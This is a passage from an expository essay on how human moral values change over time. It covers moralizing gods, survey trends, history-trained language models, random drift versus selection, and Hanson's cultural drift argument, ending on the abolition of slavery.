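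Bret Beheim and other critics then found that about 61% of the entries on moralizing gods were blank, and that the analysis had counted the blanks as evidence that there were no such gods. Most of what we know about ancient beliefs comes from writing, which societies tend to adopt after they have become complex. If a people had believed in punishing gods for a thousand years before anyone there could write, the analysis would make the belief appear to begin at about the same time as writing. When the critics treated the blanks differently, the original result disappeared.

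Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They returned to the sources, filled in many of the gaps and published new analyses, in which belief in punishing gods still tended to appear after societies had grown. A related study by the Seshat team attributed both the belief and the growth mainly to warfare and the resources that supported it. A 2015 article co-written by Morris proposed another cause of the belief, rising affluence. The critics' basic worry remains, since recoding the data can't recover what people believed before anyone wrote it down. Punishing gods may have helped strangers cooperate, but nobody has shown that large societies needed such gods in order to form.

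### The Church and the family

The Western Church's marriage rules may have changed how Europeans felt about relatives and strangers. From about 500 CE the Church banned marriage between cousins, at one point as far as sixth cousins, and opposed men having several wives. Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that these bans slowly broke up clans. People who could not marry within the clan had to find partners, allies and employers outside it. The researchers think this made people more individualistic, less conformist and readier to trust strangers.

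The researchers estimated how many centuries each population had spent under the Western Church before 1500. Countries with longer exposure had weaker kinship ties and scored higher on the predicted traits. Because countries differ in many other ways, the researchers also compared regions within European countries and found a similar pattern. They then compared adults who grew up in the same European country but whose parents came from different places. Those whose families came from societies with stronger kinship ties tended to be more conformist and less trusting of strangers. These adults grew up in the same country, so their surroundings cannot easily explain the difference.

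These comparisons make a link between kinship and psychology quite believable, but the Church's part in it is less certain. Places that had bishops early often also had Roman roads and old towns, which makes the Church's effect hard to separate from theirs. Some historians think small households were already common in northwestern Europe before the bans could have had much effect.

Mobile foragers generally have wide networks of relatives and friends rather than tight clans, and they can move to another band if they quarrel. Farming strengthened the clan, because a family that owned land needed people to inherit and defend it. If the Church then weakened the clan, Europeans became somewhat more like foragers again in this respect too. But some of their behaviour, such as giving blood to people they will never meet, has no close parallel in a foraging band.

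### Large changes and small distances

Values can change enormously and still end up near where they started. On the scores from Morris's table, values moved 3.00 from foragers to farmers and 3.16 from farmers to us, a total of 6.16, but ours are only 1.73 from the foragers'. When Hanson answered Grace by listing things that had changed, such as gender, family and work, he gave evidence of total change, but the premise that today's values are very far from Paleolithic ones is about net change. An observer in 1700 could have made a better case for that premise than anyone can now, despite the three centuries of change since.

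Hanson could reply that the best precedent for strange values is the furthest that human values have ever moved. For thousands of years most people lived by norms that foragers would probably have hated, and the later return toward forager values came too late to help a slave in Athens. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human values have always stayed close to where they began, but it also makes the precedent alarming.

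Values can also return to an earlier state without anything pulling them back, just as someone who wanders among a few towns will sometimes pass through her own. If Hanson is right that forager ways feel more natural, human psychology does exert a pull, though he doesn't expect it to overcome competition in the long run. If Morris is right, equality came back because it suited societies that ran on coal and oil, and the next source of energy may favor different values. He can imagine a future in which inequality is unthinkable, and another in which people who have merged with their technology find hierarchy even more natural than Tutankhamun did.

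## Measuring recent change with surveys and historical texts

Morris and Hanson had to infer what people in the past valued from laws, literature and economic figures. For roughly the last forty years, two survey programs have provided better evidence by asking people around the world the same moral questions every few years. Forty years is less than two of the 4,000 generations in Hanson's argument. But no earlier period has direct measurements from so many societies, so the surveys are the best way to see how fast values can change and whether the change has a direction.

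*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) used both programs to track opinions on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. The issues include divorce, euthanasia, lying, protest marches and parents beating their children.

### Why some arguments might win everywhere

The researchers were testing moral argument theory, which sorts moral arguments into six kinds. The theory assumes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, which concern what happens to individuals, can persuade nearly everyone. It assumes that arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, which concern groups and traditions, persuade only some people. These people are called moral conservatives, and everyone else is called a moral liberal.

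Supporters of gay marriage, for example, usually appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents appeal to purity and authority. The supporters' arguments persuade liberals more, so liberals who change their minds will mostly come to support it. Conservatives find both sides' arguments equally persuasive, but they hear more arguments for gay marriage as more liberals accept it, so their average opinion moves toward it too. According to the theory, the opinion better supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty has the "argument advantage" and will gradually spread through the whole society.

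In the mathematical version, *l* is the share of liberals who hold the favored opinion, *c* is the share of conservatives who hold it, and *q* is the share of liberals in the population. The share of all people who hold it is then *m* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c*. At each step, a person has a small probability *d* of hearing an argument from someone picked at random. If the argument contradicts their current opinion, a conservative switches with probability *s*, whichever opinion that is. A liberal switches to the favored opinion with probability *s*, but away from it only with probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1. The changes in one step are:

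Δ*l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*m* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *m*)]

Δ*c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

Suppose half of each group holds the opinion at the start, *a* is 0.5 and *ds* is 0.05. In the first step, liberals gain about 0.6 percentage points, while conservatives gain nothing because *l* and *c* are still equal. After that, *l* is larger than *c*, so conservatives start to follow. Change is faster when the argument advantage is larger or when there are more liberals, and if the process runs long enough, everyone agrees.

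The theory can hold even if intuition and self-interest explain far more of what any one person thinks than arguments do. If those influences push people in no particular direction, even an occasional change of mind after an argument will move the average.

### What moved, and which way

To measure argument advantages, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece how well various arguments could support each side of an issue. They averaged the ratings of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for one opinion and subtracted the average for the opposite opinion. The American and Greek results agreed closely (0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement).

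The surveys show that opinions changed in similar ways across societies. The researchers split the societies into two random halves 300 times and compared which opinions had become more or less common in each half. The correlation was always positive, ranging from 0.57 to 0.95. For 25 issues, they could also compare changes in an earlier and a later period. Those changes had a correlation of 0.66, higher than we would expect if opinions followed a random walk.

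Argument advantage predicted these changes with a correlation of 0.63, so it accounts for about 40% of the variation between issues. In the two smaller datasets that the researchers had committed in advance to analyzing, the correlations were 0.87 across ten issues and 0.54 across 15. They also found that opinions moved faster towards the favored side in societies with more moral liberals, but the 95% interval for this effect, 0.02 to 0.32, barely excludes zero.

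The table gives some examples. The rates are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of people who hold an opinion to people who don't. The last column shows how support for an opinion that half the population holds would change in ten years at each rate.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log-odds) | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 0.64 | 65% |
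| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 | 44% |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 0.36 | 59% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 0.53 | 63% |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −0.25 | 44% |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 0.14 | 53% |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 | 41% |

Three of the 33 issues had either no argument advantage or no overall change. Of the other 30, about 19 moved in the direction the theory predicts. The theory was right on about 13 of the 15 issues where the advantage was at least 0.30 in either direction, but on only about six of the 15 where it was smaller, which is no better than guessing.

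Even the 13 successes are less varied than they seem. Eleven concern sex, marriage or the roles of men and women, and homosexuality and sex before marriage each appear twice because both survey programs asked about them. The other two concern the right to protest. One broad relaxation of rules about sex and family life, together with some support for protest, would produce much the same results.

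The theory fails most clearly on immigrant rights. People think fairness and liberty favor giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for equal rights has fallen. Strimling and colleagues suggest this is because migration has increased and people worry about its social and economic effects, which a theory about fixed arguments leaves out. This is plausible, but changed circumstances could equally explain some of the theory's successes. Reliable contraception, for example, removed a practical reason to condemn sex before marriage.

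It is also hard to tell whether harm, fairness and liberty are gaining influence or loyalty, authority and purity are losing it. The researchers calculated a second advantage from the loyalty, authority and purity arguments, and its correlation with change was −0.65, about as strong as the first but in the opposite direction. People with less respect for tradition and religion might drop the old rules even if no new argument persuades them. The ratings of arguments are also recent, so some arguments may seem strong because the opinions they support had already become popular.

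### Rates that cannot have lasted

Acceptance of homosexuality rose by about 0.65 log-odds per decade, which multiplies the odds by 1.9. At that rate, acceptance that starts at 20% reaches 32% after ten years and 64% after thirty.

At the same rate, acceptance would have been 0.04% a century before the starting point, and about one person in two million a century before that. This is clearly wrong, since many Greek men in Plato's time accepted some kinds of sexual relationship between men. Acceptance must have stayed roughly level, or moved up and down, for most of the past.

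Few other issues moved as fast. The median rate across the 33 issues, ignoring direction, was 0.20, which would raise support for an opinion from 20% to 31% in thirty years. A society that changed this much would be 0.017 from its own past on that question, by Muthukrishna and colleagues' index of cultural distance. That is less than the overall distance between the United States and Canada (0.026). A society that went from 20% to 64% would be 0.20 from its own past on that question, more than the overall distance between the United States and China (0.150).

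Even the median rate can't have lasted long. It would take an opinion from 1% to 99% in about 460 years, so if the same arguments had been changing opinion at this rate since the Middle Ages, most of the issues would be settled by now, but surveys find that opinion on many of them is still divided. The theory also fits badly with the farming era, when slavery lasted for thousands of years although arguments about harm, fairness and liberty all count against it. Perhaps most people rarely heard those arguments from anyone they had to listen to, which in the model would mean a very small *d*. Schools, newspapers and votes for the poor may have raised *d*, but then we need another theory to explain when moral arguments begin to matter.

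### Inglehart's theory of growing up secure

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, argued that people who grow up poor or in danger give priority to economic stability and safety, while people who grow up secure take these for granted and care more about self-expression, individual rights and the environment. He called the second set of priorities "post-materialist". In his account, people mostly keep the priorities they formed when young, so a society's priorities change as younger generations replace older ones.

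This would explain why the change is recent, since few societies were rich before the twentieth century. It could also be combined with moral argument theory. Strimling and colleagues treat the share of moral liberals, *q*, as roughly fixed over a few decades, and note that post-materialist values look much like moral liberalism. If so, prosperity might slowly raise *q*, and arguments would then produce the remaining change. They add that researchers in Inglehart's tradition have listed norms they expect to change, but have not tried to explain why some change faster than others.

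Generational replacement is probably too slow to explain the fastest changes. If adult life lasts sixty years, about a sixth of adults are replaced each decade. For acceptance of homosexuality to rise from 20% to 32% in a decade without anyone changing their mind, the new adults would have to be 72 percentage points more accepting than the people who died. For an issue moving at the median rate, the gap would need to be only about 20 points, which is quite possible. Many people must therefore have changed their minds about homosexuality, but replacement alone could explain most of the other changes.

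If security changes values, insecurity should be able to change them back. In *Under renovation*, Chang, Chiang and Wang (2025) looked for such an effect over the short term in 459 million Reddit posts from late 2007 to the end of 2012, a period that includes the Great Recession. They counted words related to authority, fairness and other moral concerns, and general words such as "moral". When unemployment was rising faster, general moral talk was more closely linked to talk of authority and less closely linked to talk of fairness. These shifts reversed when the economy recovered.

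This suggests that some moral priorities rise and fall with the economy rather than moving steadily in one direction. But the analysis has only 63 monthly data points, and in an alternative model the result for fairness narrowly missed statistical significance. Many people were also angry at the authorities in 2009, and word counts don't separate criticism from praise.

### Crying, flirting and headphones

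Moral surveys concentrate on controversial issues, which may change the most. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary norms. The researchers asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 kinds of behavior, such as laughing, eating or arguing, would be in ten situations, including a funeral, a library and a bus. An earlier team had covered 12 of the behaviors in the same situations around 2001, so the researchers could measure twenty years of change in 22 societies, or 26 when they included data that arrived late.

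Norms had become more permissive overall, but only by 0.03 points on a six-point scale. Differences between societies are much larger. The researchers scored each society on how much weight people give to individuals rather than to loyalty, authority and purity. These scores predict a gap of about 0.9 points between Sweden and Ethiopia, the societies at the two ends. Norms vary even more between situations than between societies. For example, people nearly everywhere would object to kissing in a job interview.

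The acceptability of some behaviors changed more than the average suggests. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by 0.56 points on average. Acceptability also rose by 0.48 for listening to music on headphones and 0.28 for eating, but fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. Not all of these shifts look like changes in values. Headphones are now so common that few people notice them, so people may accept them more while caring about politeness as much as before. The greater acceptance of crying is harder to explain by new technology.

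Eriksson and colleagues based their predictions on modernization theory, Inglehart's tradition. They expected norms against inconsiderate behavior to become stricter, because care for individuals would matter more, and norms against vulgar behavior to loosen, because purity would matter less. Norms against inconsiderate behavior did become stricter, but so did norms against vulgar behavior in general, although raw ratings of how acceptable cursing is rose slightly. The researchers suggest that people may now think vulgarity harms others by offending them. That could be right, but it makes the theory much harder to test, since the theory would fit whether vulgar behavior became more or less acceptable.

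The samples were also not representative, since more than half of the participants were students and the average age was 27. With only two points in time, we can't tell whether norms changed steadily over the twenty years or suddenly, for example during the pandemic.

### The illusion of moral decline

People's impressions are a poor guide to the moral change they have lived through. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans whether other people's morality was getting better or worse. On 84% of them, a majority said it had declined, and the proportion who said so was about the same in 2019 as in 1949. A majority also reported decline on 86% of 58 similar questions asked in 59 other countries.

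In one of their own studies, they asked Americans how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times. The average rating was 5.20 for the year the participant was born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Older participants reported more total decline than younger ones, but only because they had lived longer. The decline per year was the same at all ages, which would be surprising if participants were remembering real events.

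To check whether morality had really declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert examined survey questions about the present, such as whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before. They found 107 questions that survey organizations had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from nearly 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020. The answers had not become more negative. The researchers attribute the illusion of decline to two familiar biases. People hear more about bad behavior than good, and the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones. As this explanation predicts, the perceived decline shrinks, disappears or reverses when people judge those they know well or times before they were born.

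Stable survey answers do not quite prove that behavior stayed the same. If people became less kind and also came to expect less kindness, they might keep giving the same ratings. Some questions avoid this problem by asking about particular acts, such as carrying a stranger's shopping. We also learn little from the answers about changes in what people count as good behavior. Someone in 1965 and someone in 2020 could both say that people are mostly decent, though the person in 1965 would have considered it indecent for an unmarried couple to live together.

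Respondents did notice some of these changes. For example, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. So people can recognize a specific change while being wrong about the general trend. This is a reason to be careful with the opposite impressions of human history reported by Hanson and by Garfinkel's commenter. However, the bias that Mastroianni and Gilbert found in memories may not apply to them, because neither lived through most of that history.

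### Language models that have read only old books

Text is the largest source of evidence about opinions before the surveys began. A language model learns to predict words from the words around them, and in doing so it picks up many of the writers' attitudes. Most models are trained on the modern internet, so if someone asks one to answer as a Victorian, the reply will draw on what later people have written about Victorians. Further training on old texts, as in the ProgressGym project, doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

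Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained only on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presented a smaller model trained on English writing from 1700 to 1913.

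In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to such a model changes how people see the past. They assigned about half of 240 people in Britain and the United States to chat with talkie and the rest to chat with the modern model GPT-5.5. Each participant then tried to predict how the model would complete four sentences about moral questions, including one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Before and after these tasks, participants rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

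At the start, both groups thought people had valued these things more a century ago than today. Those who went on to use talkie rated people of 100 years ago 5.49 out of 7 on average, and people of 20 years ago 5.62. Ratings for today were 0.80 lower than those for a century ago, so participants placed the whole decline in the last two decades. This fits Mastroianni and Gilbert's finding that the illusion weakens for times before people were born.

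After the session with talkie, the rating for 100 years ago fell to 4.66 while the rating for today hardly changed, and the perceived decline disappeared. In the group that used the modern model, the rating for 100 years ago fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Participants who used talkie often asked it about women's rights, race and homosexuality, and some pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups.

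The result shows how easily people's picture of the past can change, but not that the new picture is more accurate. The researchers had chosen controversial topics, and the two models gave opposing answers on ten of the 12 sentences in the pool. A participant who got an answer from talkie condemning interracial marriage may have concluded that people in the past cared less about kindness, when those people may have cared as much but extended kindness to fewer others. The models also differed in size and style as well as in training text, and participants knew which kind they were talking to. Yakura and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a twin of talkie that its makers trained on modern web text. They measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, so it may not last.

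### Whose opinions the old books contain

Old polls are the best available check on talkie's opinions. For eight of the 12 sentences, Yakura and colleagues could compare the model's usual answer with the majority view in an early Gallup poll, and the two matched on only five. Random guessing would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls came some years after the model's texts end, so opinion may have changed in between, but there are no earlier polls to use.

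A model trained on historical books may not match the values of the population, partly because most people never published anything. Suppose a tenth of the population writes all the books, and 80% of these writers accept divorce, compared with 30% of everyone else. A model that reproduced the books perfectly would put acceptance at 80%, when the true figure was 35%. Libraries narrow the selection further. In the collection that Luo and colleagues used, 97.7% of the text came from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.07% from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London court that often recorded ordinary people's speech. The researchers describe their model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview".

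Writers also disagreed. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Macaulay, a British official who promoted English education in India. A British government report of 1882 credited him with deciding the matter. The Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, well before Macaulay. Someone who asks a model what people of that time thought about Macaulay may get either answer, or a blend of the two that nobody held.

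One benchmark uses 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930 to test whether a model can respond as a particular kind of writer would have. On the tasks that required writing a new passage, the best model, a recent commercial one, scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. The conversational version of talkie scored only 32.9, even though talkie had the most purely historical training data. The strong models still exaggerated what seems most foreign about the past, using too many "thees" and "thous" and making women too pious. This error is especially serious for research on value change because it makes old values look further from ours than they were.

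Modern knowledge can also leak into the old texts, with the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues report that talkie could name the American president of 1936. Their own model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the filter had missed later volumes of some journals that began before 1913. A wrong date is easy to spot, but the researchers admit they might not notice if later social values had entered the same way.

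A more careful use of such models would be to study writing itself. Underwood and colleagues suggest selecting advice from a 1910 book of manners and measuring the probability a model assigns to it for different dates, countries and kinds of writing. This could show, for instance, that novelists treated something as normal while books of manners still condemned it. No model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

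## Telling random drift from selection and reasoning

Surveys and old books can show that a value changed and in which direction, but they seldom show why. Suppose a people gives up blood feuds over three centuries. Each generation may have copied its parents' values slightly wrong, and the errors may by chance have added up to less feuding. Or the clans that feuded most may have lost their sons in the fighting and their land to clans that settled quarrels by giving cattle as compensation. Or people may have noticed that feuds kill cousins who did nothing, and decided that this was wrong. Someone who knew only how common feuds were in each century could not tell these histories apart.

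The comparison with AI depends on which explanation is correct. An AI system that acquires strange values by accident would have plenty of precedent if chance and competition produced most of today's values, but much less if people mostly reached them by reasoning.

Random drift, selection and reasoning leave different traces. Drift has no preferred direction, so societies that have no contact with each other should change in different directions and often reverse earlier changes. Selection should push societies in similar conditions in the same direction, and those that don't change should lose wars, members or imitators. Reasoning can also move separate societies in the same direction, because people in different places can find the same argument. But it should sometimes persuade people whom the change would hurt, and people who accept an argument in one case should tend to apply it to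 similar cases. Most real changes probably combine these processes. For example, someone may think of an argument by luck, and a society that accepts it may then prosper and attract imitators.

### Schwitzgebel's test

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) outlines a way to test for random drift. He imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 parameters, each running from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, and another at −0.3 because its members think people ought to favor their own race. Under what he calls the Random Walk Theory, each parameter moves up or down by chance. People still think they see progress, because they judge the past by the values they happen to have now.

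The rival Arc of History Theory holds that some settings are objectively better and that cultures slowly move towards them. If the best setting for A is +0.8, a culture that starts nearby should stay there or soon return, while a culture at −0.6 should move towards it with some setbacks. A researcher who scored many cultures over many centuries could therefore look for values that societies seldom abandon once they hold them, and for trends that go in the same direction in different places. A random walk should produce neither, at least in the long run.

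Schwitzgebel thinks such a survey would be difficult to do well. Finding an arc could count against random drift, but it wouldn't by itself show whether selection or reasoning was the cause. After another philosopher pointed out that his two theories were not the only options, Schwitzgebel added "Capitalist Dominance", which would produce an arc without any moral merit. One of his readers suggested that larger cooperating groups outcompete smaller ones, so loyalty widens from the clan to the tribe, the nation and finally humanity. That would be selection, though it would look like moral progress.

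### How far a random walk goes

As a made-up example, suppose a value moves randomly up or down by 0.05 each generation on Schwitzgebel's scale. After *n* generations, its typical distance from the start (the standard deviation, or "spread") is 0.05√*n*. That is 1.0 after 400 generations, or 10,000 years, and 2.24 after 2,000 generations. The whole scale is only 2 units long, so by then the value must have reached the ends and turned back, and could be anywhere on it.

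Now add a pull. Suppose there is a fixed point, and each generation keeps only 95% of its parents' deviation from it before taking the same random step. If *x* is the deviation, then

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.95*x*ₙ ± 0.05

and the spread can never exceed 0.05/√(1 − 0.95²), which is about 0.16.

| Generations | Years | Spread with no pull | Spread with the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
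| 40 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 2.24 (off the scale) | 0.16 |

In both cases the value moves by about 0.05 per generation, so over 2,000 generations it travels a total distance of about 100, or fifty times the length of the scale. With the pull, it still ends up close to where it began, so fast change in the short run doesn't imply a large net change in the long run. For that, Hanson needs his separate assumption that humans are very plastic, which in this model means that the pull is weak or absent. Recent surveys are too short to show whether it is, because they cover less than two generations, and over two generations the spreads with and without the pull differ by only 0.002.

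A pull can also produce large changes if a society starts far from the fixed point. Schwitzgebel's culture at −0.6 would have to move 1.4 to reach +0.8. With a pull of 5% per generation, it would cover half that distance in about 340 years and nine tenths of it in about 1,100. The fixed point can also move when conditions change, which is roughly how Morris's energy theory would look in this model. Farming would have moved the point a long way, and values would have followed and then settled.

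The step of 0.05 is also an assumption, and it may be much too big for large populations if chance is the only cause. Suppose everyone copies the previous generation's general standard, each with an independent error of 0.05. In a band of 25 people the errors partly cancel, and the average moves by only 0.01 per generation, which adds up to a spread of about 0.45 after 2,000 generations. Among 10,000 people the average moves by 0.0005 per generation, and the spread is about 0.02. So random drift should be much stronger in small isolated bands than in nations, unless everyone in the nation copies the same few people. Hanson argues in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that people learn abstract values by guessing at them from what others do, which makes the copying noisier. The noise may cancel when many people learn from varied examples, but he thinks culture often comes from more central sources.

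### Peoples who lived apart

The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians reached Australia about two thousand generations ago. If values had drifted freely since then, in steps of 0.05, no trace of the common starting point would remain, and Aboriginal Australians and Highland Scots would be no more alike than two societies with random settings. The typical distance between two such societies across all 26 parameters is √(26 × 2/3), or about 4.2. With the pull, the typical distance would be about 1.2.

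Nobody has scored real societies on Schwitzgebel's scale, but the shared moral rules that Curry and colleagues found provide a rough check. All 54 of the societies with evidence on respect for property approved of it on the whole. If each society were independently as likely to approve as to disapprove, all 54 would agree about once in 9 quadrillion tries. Contact between societies makes the number of independent cases much smaller, but even ten independent cases would all agree only once in 512 tries.

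This is good evidence that the broad rules in that study have not wandered freely. It is not evidence about how highly people rank honor, revenge or loyalty to one's father, which varies a great deal among recorded societies. Some of Schwitzgebel's parameters may have a strong pull while others have none, in which case values could be stable in outline while their details drift randomly.

The agreement also doesn't show what caused it. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich point out in *Cultural Evolution* that foragers had spread from the Arctic tundra to the deserts of Australia long before anyone farmed. Peoples in such different places can't have agreed just because they faced the same climate or hunted the same animals. Human biology could explain the agreement, as Garfinkel suspects. Selection could too, since a band whose members never helped their relatives would probably not have lasted.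 Reasoning could also explain it, because it takes little thought to see that a camp where everyone steals will be a bad place to live.

### Societies that copy one another

The biggest mistake in this kind of research is to count societies as separate cases when their customs aren't independent. If fifty villages copied a custom from one town, they should count as one case. The scientist Francis Galton raised this problem in the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Galton asked how many of the societies had borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source.

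If mutual influence gives *n* societies an average correlation of *r* with one another, they provide about as much information on the average trend as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent societies. The 94 societies in which Strimling and colleagues tracked moral opinions would count as about nine independent ones if *r* were 0.1, and about three if it were 0.3. Opinions changed in similar ways in random halves of those societies, but people in both halves may have watched the same films and read the same news.

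Conquest makes it harder to tell drift from selection and reasoning. The philosopher William MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that what looks like convergence is often one powerful culture exporting its ways, and he gave monogamy as an example. Most societies in history have allowed men several wives, but European states spread monogamy through their colonies, and other countries adopted it to imitate rich and well-armed ones. There are arguments that monogamy helps an economy, but he doubts that the people who adopted it had such benefits in mind. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* lists suits, golf, lawns and tea among the things the world took over from the British. A value can spread in the same way because the culture that holds it is powerful, even if the value did nothing to make that culture powerful and nobody was argued into it. Once it is widespread, it will look as if selection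 or reasoning had favored it.

A long trend within one society is also weak evidence of a cause. One of Schwitzgebel's readers described a random walk with momentum, in which a value that is rising will probably keep rising for a while. Suppose each generation has a 90% chance of moving in the same direction as the one before. A run in one direction will then last ten generations on average, or 250 years. That is about as long as the period since industrialization began, so chance could easily produce a steady trend over that time. At the same 90% rate, the long-run spread of outcomes is also three times what it would be without momentum.

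Schwitzgebel agreed, and said this is why it may be better to compare different cultures, since random drift should move some of them in the opposite direction. This works only for cultures that had little contact with each other. The centuries with the best records are also the ones with the most contact, so they provide the fewest independent cases.

### Whether modern culture has escaped selection

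Hanson, who writes often about "cultural drift", uses "drift" more broadly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he divides change into selection, programs (evolved ways of responding to circumstances such as wealth or crowding), and drift, which is everything else. His "drift" therefore includes random drift and also reforms that people argue for, unless those reforms happen to help their culture last. He thinks most drift in this sense is now maladaptive, making cultures worse at surviving and reproducing.

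Hanson's *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the speed, the bumps and the driver's reactions are all within certain limits. Selection likewise needs enough variety among cultures and enough pressure on them, and it has to keep up with changes in the surroundings and in the culture itself. He argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures and population doubled only about once in a thousand years. If a village culture took up a harmful custom, war, famine or disease might destroy it, and neighbors would take its place.

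Since then, in his account, nation-states have forced the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and these have largely merged into a single world culture of elites. The remaining cultures are rich, healthy and mostly at peace, so they rarely die out. Meanwhile the economy grows far faster than it used to, and people admire activists who make culture change even faster. Technology and business practices still do well because one person or firm can try something new alone, which nobody can do with a new norm about marriage.

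In *Why Modernist Value Changes?* he also blames confidence in reasoning. He says modern people saw technology improve, credited reason too much and practical trial too little, and then trusted reason to choose their values as well. If he is right, reasoning has influenced recent values more than his usual argument about AI suggests, though he thinks the influence has been bad.

Hanson's evidence comes from companies, which are about the size of many ancient societies and easier to study. Their managers can hire, fire and give orders, and can make a fortune by keeping the company's culture healthy, but the cultures still tend to decay. Hanson says most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones rather than from firms improving. The host, Jim Rutt, had turned around two companies, and at one of them only 10 of the 110 original employees were left after a year. He guessed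 that about a third of such attempts succeed.

Hanson is probably right that company cultures are hard to control, but the decay of successful firms is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Most new firms fail, so those doing well after ten years were partly lucky, as Rutt and Hanson both acknowledge. Their performance would tend to decline afterwards even if their cultures stayed the same.

Hanson's main example of drift in human society is the fall in birth rates. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post on cultural evolution, objects that this is the opposite of drift as biologists understand it. People used to get most of their ideas from their families, so ideas that led to few children tended to die out with the families that held them. Now people get most of their ideas from strangers, and an idea can spread widely even if it uses up the time and money its holders would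 have spent on children. On this account, selection is as strong as ever, but it favors ideas that spread well between people, even if those people have fewer descendants as a result.

This seems a better explanation than chance. Random drift should have raised birth rates in about half of the rich countries, but they fell nearly everywhere. Hanson can accept this, since in *Our Big Oops* he counts the return to forager ways as drift too, alongside random walks. But a force that moves most societies in the same direction is closer to Schwitzgebel's magnetic values than to his random walk, so it does not support the idea that values could end up anywhere.

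The economist Nunn (2022) offers an explanation that doesn't require values to have drifted. Following tradition is often a good strategy, but traditions change slowly, so they can stop being useful when the world changes. He calls this "mismatch". For example, a couple may have the same values as their great-grandparents, including a rule that one should not have children before earning a secure living. The rule would once have delayed parenthood until 22, but when training lasts until 30, it may leave them with one child or none.

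Selection may also be slower rather than absent. The Amish and Haredim, whose descendants Hanson expects to take over within a few centuries, have been doubling every twenty years. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and at that rate there would be 13 billion in 300 years. That is very unlikely, because they would run out of farmland and many of their children would probably leave. But if anything like it happened, selection would again be shaping culture.

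Hanson's forecast that civilization will decline in the meantime depends on innovation falling along with population. In *Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument*, a skeptic doubts that progress depends so closely on the number of people, and the reply is that the best models and data support this link. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks that scientific institutions have made progress less sensitive to population. Hanson concedes that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people. He has doubted that it will arrive in time, but that doubt is hard to share given the pace of AI progress.

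It is also somewhat unclear why anyone should want adaptive values. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that Hanson's reasoning may be circular, because he blames modern culture for escaping selection, yet wants to save parts of it, such as open inquiry, from the cultures that would replace it under selection. He answers that lineages with maladaptive values disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs values that last. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because cultures with terrible values can last for a very long time, as slaveholding cultures did.

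### How slavery became unacceptable

The abolition of slavery is the best test case because the change was enormous and historians can follow it almost person by person. In 1750 slavery was legal in much of the world, and today no country permits it. The British campaign against the slave trade began in the 1780s. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire.

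MacAskill treats abolition as contingent, meaning that it could easily not have happened. He suggests that a world with today's technology might have had about an even chance of keeping slavery, or perhaps a higher one. He relies heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, but *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) says that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the contingency of activists' choices.

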